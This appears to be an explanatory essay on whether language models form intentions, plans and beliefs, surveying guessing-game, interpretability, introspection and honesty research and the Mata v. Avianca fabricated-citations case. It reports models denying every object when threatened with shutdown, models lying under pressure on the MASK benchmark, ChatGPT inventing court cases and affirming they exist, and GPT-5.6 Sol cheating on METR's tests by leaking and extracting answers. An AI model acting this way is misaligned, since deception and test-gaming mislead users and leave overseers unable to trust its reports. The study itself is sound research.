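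They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 300 games per condition, covering every possible order of each list. No model denied every object when the prompt contained only the rules of the game. Telling the models that they would lose by answering yes to the correct guess made little difference. GPT-4o still never denied every object, while Gemini did so in 1.28 per cent of games and Qwen in 0.32 per cent. When the models were threatened with being shut down if they lost, Gemini denied every object in 26.72 per cent of games and Qwen in 42 per cent, but GPT-4o still never did.

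These denials do not prove that the models kept their choices and hid them, and they leave open whether any denial is a lie. Because the model rewrites its selected object on each turn, it could write "pear" when asked about the apple and "apple" when asked about the pear. Each "no" would then match the object written beside it, and the model would have avoided losing by changing its choice. The 0 per cent rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because a model that answered yes in two copies would not count as deceptive either.

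### Choices that a model writes down

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of written and unwritten choices. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and shows where each correctly guessed letter appears. The researchers had a model host the game for four turns and then copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret word was a specific candidate, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that fitted the same clues. The model passed only if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected all the alternatives.

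The researchers played 50 games with each of four models that write out their reasoning, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. When the program discarded this reasoning after every turn, which the researchers say standard chat interfaces do, the models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. When the program kept it, they passed in 82 to 98 per cent. Short private notes could also work. In the most successful design, a separate step rewrote the notes after each turn, and the models passed in 76 to 100 per cent of games.

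Written reasoning was less effective in a second game, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness. When their reasoning was kept, the four models passed in 16 to 82 per cent of games. This was partly because some models named the illness aloud, which counted as a failure even if the model never changed the illness.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model cannot play properly if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the clues fit both "planet" and "basket", and the player asks whether the word contains an "n". The right answer is yes for "planet" and no for "basket". But the conversation so far is the same for either word, so the model has the same probability of answering yes, and it cannot be right in both cases.

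The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret. A host that always chose "planet" could work out every answer from the rules alone, without remembering anything. A model can therefore behave consistently without a record if the conversation leads it to the same choice every time. GPT-OSS-120B tended to choose "planet", but it passed in only 12 per cent of games when the program discarded its reasoning.

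The researchers also demonstrated the problem in Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary settled on "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the user then asked whether the word contained an "A", Gemini's new reasoning treated the word as "JUNGLE", and it answered no. Under further questioning, all three chatbots replied that they had no stored word. With only one demonstration per chatbot, the results don't show how often this failure occurs, and products that keep hidden reasoning between turns may do better.

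### Asking which reading the model meant

If a chatbot writes "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", a user can ask which meaning it intended. If it replies "I meant that the boy was carrying the briefcase", it may be reporting a choice it had already made or making the choice on the spot.

Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick that shows how convincing a choice made on the spot can be. They asked models to think of four numbers without naming them, repeat the list, move some of them around, set one aside and discard the rest until one was left. If the player follows the instructions, the last number always matches the one set aside. Without written reasoning, most models got a match in fewer than 6 per cent of attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, got a match in all 150 attempts.

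Huang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1's perfect score to its written reasoning, which works as a scratchpad. But all the instructions were still in the conversation when the model had to name the two numbers, so it could have picked four numbers then and worked through the whole trick from the beginning. The score shows that the model could give a consistent account, but it may not have chosen those numbers when it was first asked to think of them.

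The same is true of the summary. The report about Frank is still in the conversation when the user asks for a clarification, so the model can give the right explanation even if it had not settled on either reading when it wrote the summary. That explanation would still help a user who wants to know what happened to the boy, but it would be poor evidence of what the summary meant.

Deleting the report before asking would not solve the problem. The model would have to reread the summary without the text that might have led it to one interpretation, much like a stranger who found the sentence on a piece of paper.

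Hidden reasoning could provide better evidence. If the model wrote "the boy was carrying the briefcase" before producing the summary, and the program kept this text, the model's later reply could report something it had already decided. If the interface discards the reasoning, the model loses this record, although the company may still have a copy.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. In Hangman, GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several different words in separate copies of the same game, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to reject them all. A chatbot might similarly answer yes to both "Did you mean that the boy had the briefcase?" and "Did you mean that Frank used it as a weapon?" Asking an open question at least avoids suggesting an answer.

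### Measuring agreement with semantic entropy

A single clarification may be due to chance, so researchers can sample many and measure how much they agree. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can detect some hallucinations. They called these confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

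The method first samples several answers to the same question. A second model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of Canada with "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The two answers that name Toronto form one group, and the others form a group each. The wide disagreement is a sign that the model may be making its answers up. (The capital is Ottawa.)

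The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, *p* is the share of the answers in each group, and the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The shares in the Canadian example are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is about 1.04 nats. Other versions, including the one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection methods, also use the probability the model assigned to each answer.

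Suppose a researcher returns ten times to the point just after the briefcase summary and asks how the briefcase was involved. Each reply says either that the boy was carrying it or that Frank used it as a weapon. The entropy depends on the split:

- 10 to 0: −(1 × ln 1) = 0.
- 9 to 1: −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats.
- 5 to 5: −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats, the highest possible value for two groups.

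The researcher has to sample clarifications, because sampling the summary could hide the ambiguity. If the model produced "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" ten times, all ten would fall into one group and the entropy would be 0, even though the sentence has two readings.

Ten samples could also easily miss an uncommon reading. If the model had a 10 per cent chance of giving the weapon reading each time, the chance that all ten replies gave the other reading would be 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which tests the method on individual claims, uses 25 samples. That would reduce the chance to about 7 per cent.

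### Why agreement is not yet an intention

Even a 10 to 0 split in a very large sample would show only that the model has a stable tendency to explain the summary one way. That tendency might come from the report, from the question, or from a general preference for the less violent reading. None of these sources requires the model to have settled on a reading before it wrote the summary.

An intention in Bratman's sense would also have to constrain what the model does next. A researcher could test this by asking the model other questions that depend on the reading, such as whether the boy still had his briefcase afterwards or whether the police should look for a weapon. If the answers were consistent, an interpretationist would have good reason to attribute an intention. But the model's report could again explain the consistency, and someone who thinks an intention must come before the words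 would want evidence from the model's internal states.

High entropy is more informative in one respect, because an even split would suggest that the model had no definite reading in mind, as with the continuations of "Liz poked him". But the model might have had one while writing the summary and lost it before answering, as Gemini lost "GALAXY".

A model's failure to remember a secret word in a guessing game is weak evidence that it never settles on a reading when it writes a summary. The game requires an arbitrary choice that lasts for several turns, and nothing in the conversation favours one object over another. When a model summarises a report, the report does favour one reading, and the model would need to hold on to it only for a sentence.

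Later research has also found that wrong answers often have low entropy. *Semantic Energy* (2025) criticises semantic entropy for treating an answer as reliable whenever all the samples agree, and proposes a different measure for such cases. It reports that this measure separates right from wrong answers more than 13 per cent better on average when semantic entropy is low.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that, among questions a model answered with a hallucination, the share for which all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39 per cent on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, to 99 per cent on a set of financial summaries. The entropy in these cases was 0, so the method could not flag the error. Individual token probabilities often still showed some uncertainty, but many errors went undetected with them too.

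The result for financial summaries is a reason for caution in the briefcase example, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. If the model wrongly stated in all ten clarifications that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon, the entropy would be 0, the same as if all ten were right.

If the model's reasoning before it wrote "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" recorded that the boy was carrying the briefcase, there is good reason to call the summary true but badly worded. If there is no such record and the clarifications split evenly, the model had probably not settled on a reading, so nothing it intended makes the summary true or false about how the briefcase was involved. If there is no record but all ten clarifications have the boy carrying the briefcase, the user can accept them as an accurate correction, but they don't show whether the summary was already true when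 the model wrote it.

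## Experiments on whether a model planned the words it produced

The vectors a model computes before it writes anything can be better evidence of a plan than a clarification it gives afterwards. Rhyming verse is a convenient test because a poet who wants a line to rhyme usually has to think of its last word before choosing the others.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could complete the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers took the model's internal state at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second, separated it into components, and identified one that seemed to represent "rabbit".

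When the researchers suppressed this component, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too. One new line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropped the comparison with an animal. When the researchers added a component for "green", the model produced "green" even though it neither rhymed nor suited the subject.

The interventions are important because a vector can contain information about a later word without the model using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably predict its later outputs from its internal state, but the task requires no planning. The paper therefore sets two conditions for planning. A state that represents a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and must also cause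 it to produce earlier words that prepare for it. The "rabbit" component appears to meet both conditions.

### Planning in other models

Maar and colleagues point out that Anthropic's evidence consists of a small number of persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot inspect. They tried a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, which are groups of words that rhyme with one another. For each family, they averaged a model's vectors at the end of 85 lines. To move a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they changed its vector *v* at a single token to

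*v* + 1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick").

The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without interference, except for a few models that already rhymed poorly. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes for "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

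This does not prove that the model planned the rhyme. The method worked most reliably at the last word of the first line, where the vector probably records how that line ended. Changing it might make the model continue as if the first line had ended in "night", but the model might still select a rhyme only at the end of the second line. In a better test, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words in the second line were already leading toward the rhyme.

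Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models they tested, the smallest two always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. They found components for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such components to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Multiplying random components did not help.

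Their results for couplets were much weaker. The Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models, call implicit planning a universal mechanism. The two groups disagree partly because Maar and colleagues count a small effect on the middle of a line as planning, and the other group does not. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that models also differ. In three model families, information that could support a plan appeared at the line break as models grew larger, but whether a model used it there depended on the model's size and design. The "rabbit" result is therefore good evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not about every chatbot. Both groups found more planning in larger models, so models much larger than the ones they tested may plan more than these results suggest.

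### Putting a word in the model's mouth

People can also use a plan to check what they said. Someone who meant to say "cats" but said "rats" can recognise the slip because the word does not match her plan. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models make a similar comparison. Lindsey was also the first author of the couplet study.

Lindsey gave a model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked it to name the word it thought about. Before the model could answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", at the start of its answer as though the model had written it, a technique called a prefill. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

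Lindsey repeated the test, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's internal state while it processed the sentence. He had obtained the vector by recording the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average state for 100 other words. With the vector added, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". The conversation's text had not changed, so rereading the text alone could not explain the different answers.

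He tested 50 sentence-word pairs and had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each reply disowned the word. Two controls support his interpretation. Injecting the vector for a random word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone does not explain the change. He also did not get the same effect when he injected the right vector after the prefill, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word. In a separate check, he had the model repeat the original sentence to make sure the injection had not overwritten it.

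The effect was significant only when Lindsey injected the vector within a certain range of layers, and it peaked slightly past the middle of the network. Of the nine released Claude models he tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed it most strongly, and many of the others showed it more weakly.

Lindsey did not count a model as disowning the word if it first claimed the word and then backed away from the claim. In the published "bread" example, Opus 4.1 did this after making up a bizarre explanation of why bread had come to mind. A lower rate of disowning therefore does not mean that the models always stood by their claims.

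It is also unclear what the injected vector imitated. Lindsey suggests that it might make the model treat the word as one it had planned to say. But he added it while the model was reading the sentence, and the prompt asked for a word that the sentence brought to mind. The vector might instead have made bread seem related to the sentence, making "bread" a reasonable answer. In this task, thinking of a word and planning to say it are nearly the same thing, so the experiment can't separate them.

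### A topic stored before the answer

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied choices a model makes without injection. They gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests in eight areas, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." Across 50 answers to each request, the post-trained model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model, which had only been pre-trained. As in the guessing games, this could reflect a strong preference rather than a choice.

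They then inserted openings that the model would not normally have chosen. For example, "Haggis is" is an acceptable way to begin an answer to "Think of a food", but the post-trained model's predictions for the rest of the answer were less certain with that prompt than when the same words followed "Describe haggis". This happened in all eight areas. The base model showed the reverse pattern. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the post-trained model had settled on a topic before its first word, and that the inserted opening conflicted with it.

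To test this directly, the researchers told the model that in half of all cases, researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the request and then say whether this had happened. A language model saves results for each token it processes and uses them, through self-attention, when it processes later tokens. After the model had processed an open request, the researchers replaced the saved results for the user's words with those from a request for a specific topic, without changing the visible conversation.

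When the model had chosen its own topic, it correctly reported that nobody had written its opening. Replacing the saved results with those for a different topic led it to report a prefill in all eight areas, for at least one of the times the researchers tried in each. Replacing the results from the first token of the answer worked in five of the eight.

The researchers also tried the opposite change in the five areas where the model reliably noticed short prefills. Before the change, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that someone had written the opening. After they replaced the saved results with those for the matching topic, the probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four areas. The replacement still worked when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. This suggests the model compares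 its answer with the stored information only when it has to give a verdict.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored information as the model's intended topic. But the saved results also record what the user asked. After the replacement, the model may have processed the conversation as if the user had asked for a description of haggis. An answer about pizza would then look out of place because it ignored the request, and an answer about haggis would look normal. The researchers could rule this out by swapping the saved results of two open requests, such as "Think of a food" and "Pick a dish", if the model usually answered them with different foods. Since neither request names a food, a changed verdict would be much better evidence that the model had stored a choice of its own.

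The verdict experiments used only one model and simple requests. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that their models were well behind the most capable ones of the time. They also did not test long tasks in which a model's own text alternates with documents and search results.

### How reliable the reports are

These experiments depend partly on models' reports about themselves, which are often wrong. In another test, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

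Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of the trials with coherent replies, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

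Two further results support this explanation. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, Qwen reported a thought about as often as before, but named the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and that the continuing injection then makes them more likely to say the right word. The evidence for detection is also imperfect, because at one setting an injection led Qwen to claim in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

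*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the internals of Gemma3-27B, where detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely different parts of the network. It also found that training can suppress these reports. After the researchers removed a component associated with refusing requests, the model reported 63.8 per cent of injections, up from 10.8 per cent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A chatbot's denial that it had a plan is therefore poor evidence that it didn't have one.

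Lederman and Mahowald did not test the prefill experiment, so their conclusion may not apply to it. If the model had noticed only that something unusual had happened, a vector for any word should have affected its verdict on "bread" in much the same way. But only the vector for the matching word had the effect Lindsey was looking for. So a model may be able to check a given word against an earlier state even if it can't describe that state.

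A model's explanation for its verdict deserves less trust than the verdict itself. In one transcript that Asvin G. and Lindsey published, the model correctly reported a prefill and gave the reason that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. Yet in their main experiment they reversed such verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so the answer's tone could not have caused the reversal.

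In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict their own words. They asked ten models to name a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the answer they would give to a prompt, without writing out any reasoning. The models were right in 38 to 60 per cent of cases. Across the full set of tasks, which also included predicting their own choices in ethical dilemmas, the models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. This suggests that they have some information about their own behaviour that outsiders lack, but they were wrong about their next few words too often for their reports of their plans to be reliable.

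### Plans and predictions

A sceptic can accept all the measurements and still deny that they bear on intention. Any good predictor of couplets would represent likely rhymes before they appear, and predicting what one will do is different from intending to do it. For example, a woman can predict that she will fall asleep during a lecture without intending to.

But her prediction does not normally put her to sleep, whereas the state representing "rabbit" helps to produce that word and changes the words leading up to it. The prefill experiment suggests another difference. When it doesn't rain as forecast, the mistake is in the forecast, but the models treated the word "bread" as the mistake, as a speaker would if she said a word she had not planned. This is only suggestive, since Lindsey notes that developers train Claude to resist prefills, and the model may have learned its reply as part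 of that behaviour.

The couplets also show that these states satisfy little of Bratman's account. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, much as a person who planned to rhyme would look for another word. But when they injected "green", the model ended the line with it, and the couplet no longer rhymed. A person who intended to write a couplet would normally reject a word that ruined it. The state guided the line, but nothing seems to have checked it against the aim of writing a couplet. The state also had to last for only one line, and the experiment gives no reason to think it would constrain anything the model wrote afterwards.

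It is still reasonable to call these states plans for words or topics and to count them as commitments. An interpretationist might also call them intentions. Neither conclusion requires the model to have a communicative intention, because a state can lead the model to write "rabbit" without being aimed at a reader.

### From a planned word to a planned reading

These studies all looked at which word or topic a model planned, rather than which reading of an ambiguous sentence it planned. In the briefcase summary, "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" has the same words on both readings, so a model could plan the word "briefcase" from the start without settling whether Frank used it to hit the boy or the boy had it.

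The same methods could address the question. Researchers would first write many pairs of reports that differ in one fact. In one pair, for example, the first report would say that a boy was carrying a briefcase when Frank hit him, and the second that Frank hit him using a briefcase. Other pairs would involve different people, objects and actions, so that the results did not depend on violence or briefcases. The researchers would record the model's vectors just before it wrote the first word of each summary and calculate the average difference between the two kinds of report, as Maar and colleagues did for rhymes.

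They would then insert the same ambiguous summary in every case and have the model continue the story without access to the report, since it could otherwise work out the right reading again. If it described the boy picking up his briefcase, it must have got that reading from something other than the report. Next, they would add the vector for the weapon reading before the summary began. If the model uses this state to settle the reading, it should now continue with Frank dropping his weapon. Adding the vector only after the summary, or adding one for an unrelated difference, should not have the same effect. If the model wrote its own summary instead, the vector should make unambiguous versions such as "Frank used a briefcase to hit the boy" more common.

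An injection shows what a model can do, but not what it normally does, so the researchers would also have to remove the relevant component from ordinary runs in which the model wrote the ambiguous summary itself. If the model's continuations consistently described the boy's briefcase before the removal but varied between the two readings afterward, the component had probably been keeping the reading fixed.

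One more comparison would be necessary, because the component might represent what happened rather than what the sentence was going to claim. Suppose the report states that the boy was carrying the briefcase but quotes a witness who falsely says that Frank used it as a weapon, and the user asks for a summary of only the witness's statement. If the model's state before the summary matched the witness's claim and not the facts, that state would be much closer to a plan to express a particular reading.

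If such a test found that the model had planned the true reading before writing "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", and that this plan guided the sentence, we would have good reason to call the summary true but badly worded. If it found a plan for the weapon reading, the summary would be false. If the model had planned only the words, its plan would not make the summary true or false about the briefcase's role. The studies of rhymes and prefills make it plausible that a model could plan a reading, but they don't show that this model did.

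## An invented court citation as mistake, lie or indifference to truth

People who judge a chatbot's answer usually can't look inside the model for a plan, and they often describe a wrong answer as they would a person's. A federal court in New York dealt with some badly wrong answers in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the deadline, and then asked for cases in which courts had held this. Judge Castel (2023) wrote in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

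Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the argument without reading any of the cases it cited. Six of them did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly decided by a federal appeals court. When the court demanded copies of the cases, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. In the *Varghese* excerpt, a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who missed an overbooked flight.

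Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In his *Affidavit* (2023), he wrote that he had "no intent to deceive" and that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. This suggested that he had checked before filing. Two weeks later, he declared that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. The reply convinced him that ChatGPT was answering "without regard for the truth".

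The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm after finding that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. When LoDuca asked for more time, he said he was on vacation, although he knew that Schwartz was the one who was away. The judge called this statement a lie. He did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had lied.

### What a mistake, a lie and bullshit require

A person makes a mistake when she tries to say something true and fails. ChatGPT made a mistake in this sense only if it was trying to supply real cases. People also say that a faulty thermostat is mistaken about the temperature, but they mean only that it fails to do what its makers built it to do. Calling *Varghese* a mistake in this second sense assumes that the developers had an intention, but not that the model did.

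A lie requires more than a false statement that someone could rely on. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition, on which a liar makes a statement she believes to be false and intends someone to accept it as true. LoDuca's statement about his vacation fits this definition. ChatGPT's reply about *Varghese* fits only if ChatGPT believed that the case did not exist and intended Schwartz to believe that it did.

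Conscious avoidance falls between an honest mistake and a lie. Under the sanctions order, a person consciously avoids a fact when he is aware that it is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. The judge found that Schwartz had done this because he had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. A model could do something comparable only if one of its internal states represented the case as probably invented.

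The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing about a book she hasn't read does not. Some of what she says may even be true. Frankfurt added a requirement, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The student wants her teacher to think that she is reporting what she read.

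### The argument that ChatGPT doesn't care

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, and they mention the fake court decisions as an example. They distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, as with the bluffing student, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth.

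They argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions, even when its answers are correct. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they will reflect its design, which in their view is meant to produce text that seems human and convincing. True sentences may often serve this aim, because people write more truths than one would expect by chance, but the system is still not aiming at truth.

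They are more cautious about hard bullshit. They suggest that ChatGPT's function is to appear to be a speaker with beliefs and aims. Its developers arrived at the system through a process similar to selection, and some philosophers think selection can give a thing goals. If this function amounts to an intention, ChatGPT tries to mislead people about what it is doing. Even if the function isn't an intention, they say, a person who uses ChatGPT to write an essay may be bullshitting. That description doesn't fit Schwartz very well, because by his own account he wanted real cases, and the fake ones only harmed him.

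*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) quotes a 2023 apology from ChatGPT that includes a stock sentence beginning "As an AI language model, I strive to provide accurate and helpful information". The sentence is some evidence both for and against calling ChatGPT's output hard bullshit. A system whose purpose was to pass for a person would be unlikely to call itself a language model. But if ChatGPT is indifferent to accuracy, the rest of the sentence misdescribes what it does. Hard bullshit involves this kind of misdescription, though the sentence would count as hard bullshit only if something intended it to misdescribe.

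### Whether training makes a model care about accuracy

The first half of the argument for soft bullshit moves too quickly from having no intentions to being indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of claims. But the thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" also produces text that looks like a claim. It cares about nothing, yet its display is not bullshit, because the temperature controls it. Whether a machine's output is bullshit depends on how far the truth influences it.

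The truth has some influence on a chatbot through training. Wheeler, who gave the thermostat example, holds that ChatGPT's developers designed it to give true answers. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting inaccurate writing as much as accurate writing, but in post-training raters can mark down wrong answers, and developers can reward the model for solving mathematical problems whose answers a program checks. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the amount of computation used in training and accuracy on neutral questions. This correlation could come from pre-training alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the truth makes no difference to what models output.

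Hicks and colleagues could answer that the developers want accuracy and the model only produces whatever earned a reward. This answer is good where nobody checks the facts. A rater who did not look up *Varghese* would have seen a plausible name, a court and a page number, and might have scored the reply highly. Marking rules that give credit for lucky guesses could also reward invented answers. So a model's answers may depend on what is true about arithmetic but hardly at all on what is true about obscure court decisions. "Indifferent to truth" is a fair description of how ChatGPT produced the invented cases, but not of everything a chatbot outputs.

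Another objection is that models may have something like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues quote Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think it likely that the models behind advanced chatbots have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus and colleagues doubt this, and think it may be enough for users to treat a chatbot's statements as assertions in a kind of make-believe, an idea they take from Fintan Mallory. People similarly use Orion's belt to find a star without believing that there is a hunter in the sky. On this view, Schwartz could have checked the claim that the case "does indeed exist" and found it false without supposing that ChatGPT had any attitude to it, and the false claim could not be a lie.

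### Comparing what a model outputs under pressure

If models have something like beliefs, researchers can look for cases in which a model contradicts its own beliefs. Ren and colleagues built a benchmark called MASK to do this, with 1,500 human-written examples. Each example concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by requesting a press statement that the truth would undermine. The researchers also ask about the fact three times in separate neutral prompts. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about it. A second model identifies the answer in each response, and a program compares the answers.

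Ren and colleagues treat the answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally as its belief, and its answer under pressure as its statement. They count the model as lying if its statement differs from its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. A model can therefore be inaccurate without lying, or lie by saying something true that contradicts its belief. They do not count a lie if the model evades the question under pressure or if its neutral answers vary.

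They tested 30 models in March 2025. Of the ten whose figures they published, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to lie more, with a correlation of −0.60 between computation and honesty. All of these models are now old, so the percentages don't show how often the chatbots people use in late 2026 lie.

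The results are good evidence that a model can output a falsehood under pressure even though it gives the right answer when asked plainly. This differs from inventing a case, which is more like a student bluffing because he has no better answer. Someone who agrees with Hicks and colleagues could still say that the models produced whatever suited each prompt, a true answer to a plain question and a false one to a request for spin. But a person who did this would know the truth and put it aside, so we would not call her merely indifferent to it.

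The benchmark assumes the intention that a lie requires. Ren and colleagues write that intent to mislead is "built into the fabric of the examples" and that they do not check for it separately. They tried to avoid obvious fiction and silly requests, so that someone could plausibly use the output to deceive. That makes the output dangerous, but the intention to deceive might belong entirely to the person who asked for it. A press officer who drafts a false statement on instructions may intend the public to believe it, or may only intend to finish the job.

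They offer two more pieces of evidence. For the first, they removed the pressure after GPT-4o had responded and asked it whether its earlier statement was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. This supports the claim about belief more than the claim about intention, since a model that has learned the poverty rate can recognise a false figure in the conversation, whatever led to it.

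The second comes closer to an intention. The researchers had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and worked out from these choices how much each model valued honesty. Models that valued honesty more lied less often. An interpretationist should count this as evidence that models have intentions, because attributing one value to a model helps explain both its choices and how often it lies. But the same post-training could have taught a model both to choose the honest option in a list and to refuse a dishonest request, without any aim connecting the two.

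ChatGPT's reply about *Varghese* resembles "Doubling Down", one of the benchmark's six categories, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes as a test of whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already generated. But Schwartz's question, "Is Varghese a real case", put no pressure on ChatGPT to lie. It is much more like one of the neutral prompts, and by the benchmark's standard a consistent yes would show that ChatGPT believed the case was real. The reply would then be inaccurate but not a lie. If ChatGPT had answered yes in some fresh conversations and no in others, it would have had no belief to contradict. Only a consistent no elsewhere would support calling the reply a lie, and nobody reported such a test.

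### How a label changes a published score

The choice of label can greatly change a result. The honesty score in MASK is 100 per cent minus the percentage of lies, so a model that refused every request would score 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4, but none of the models for which Ren and colleagues show a full breakdown was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. Much of Claude's score therefore came from examples in which it evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

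The word "cheating" had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

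METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

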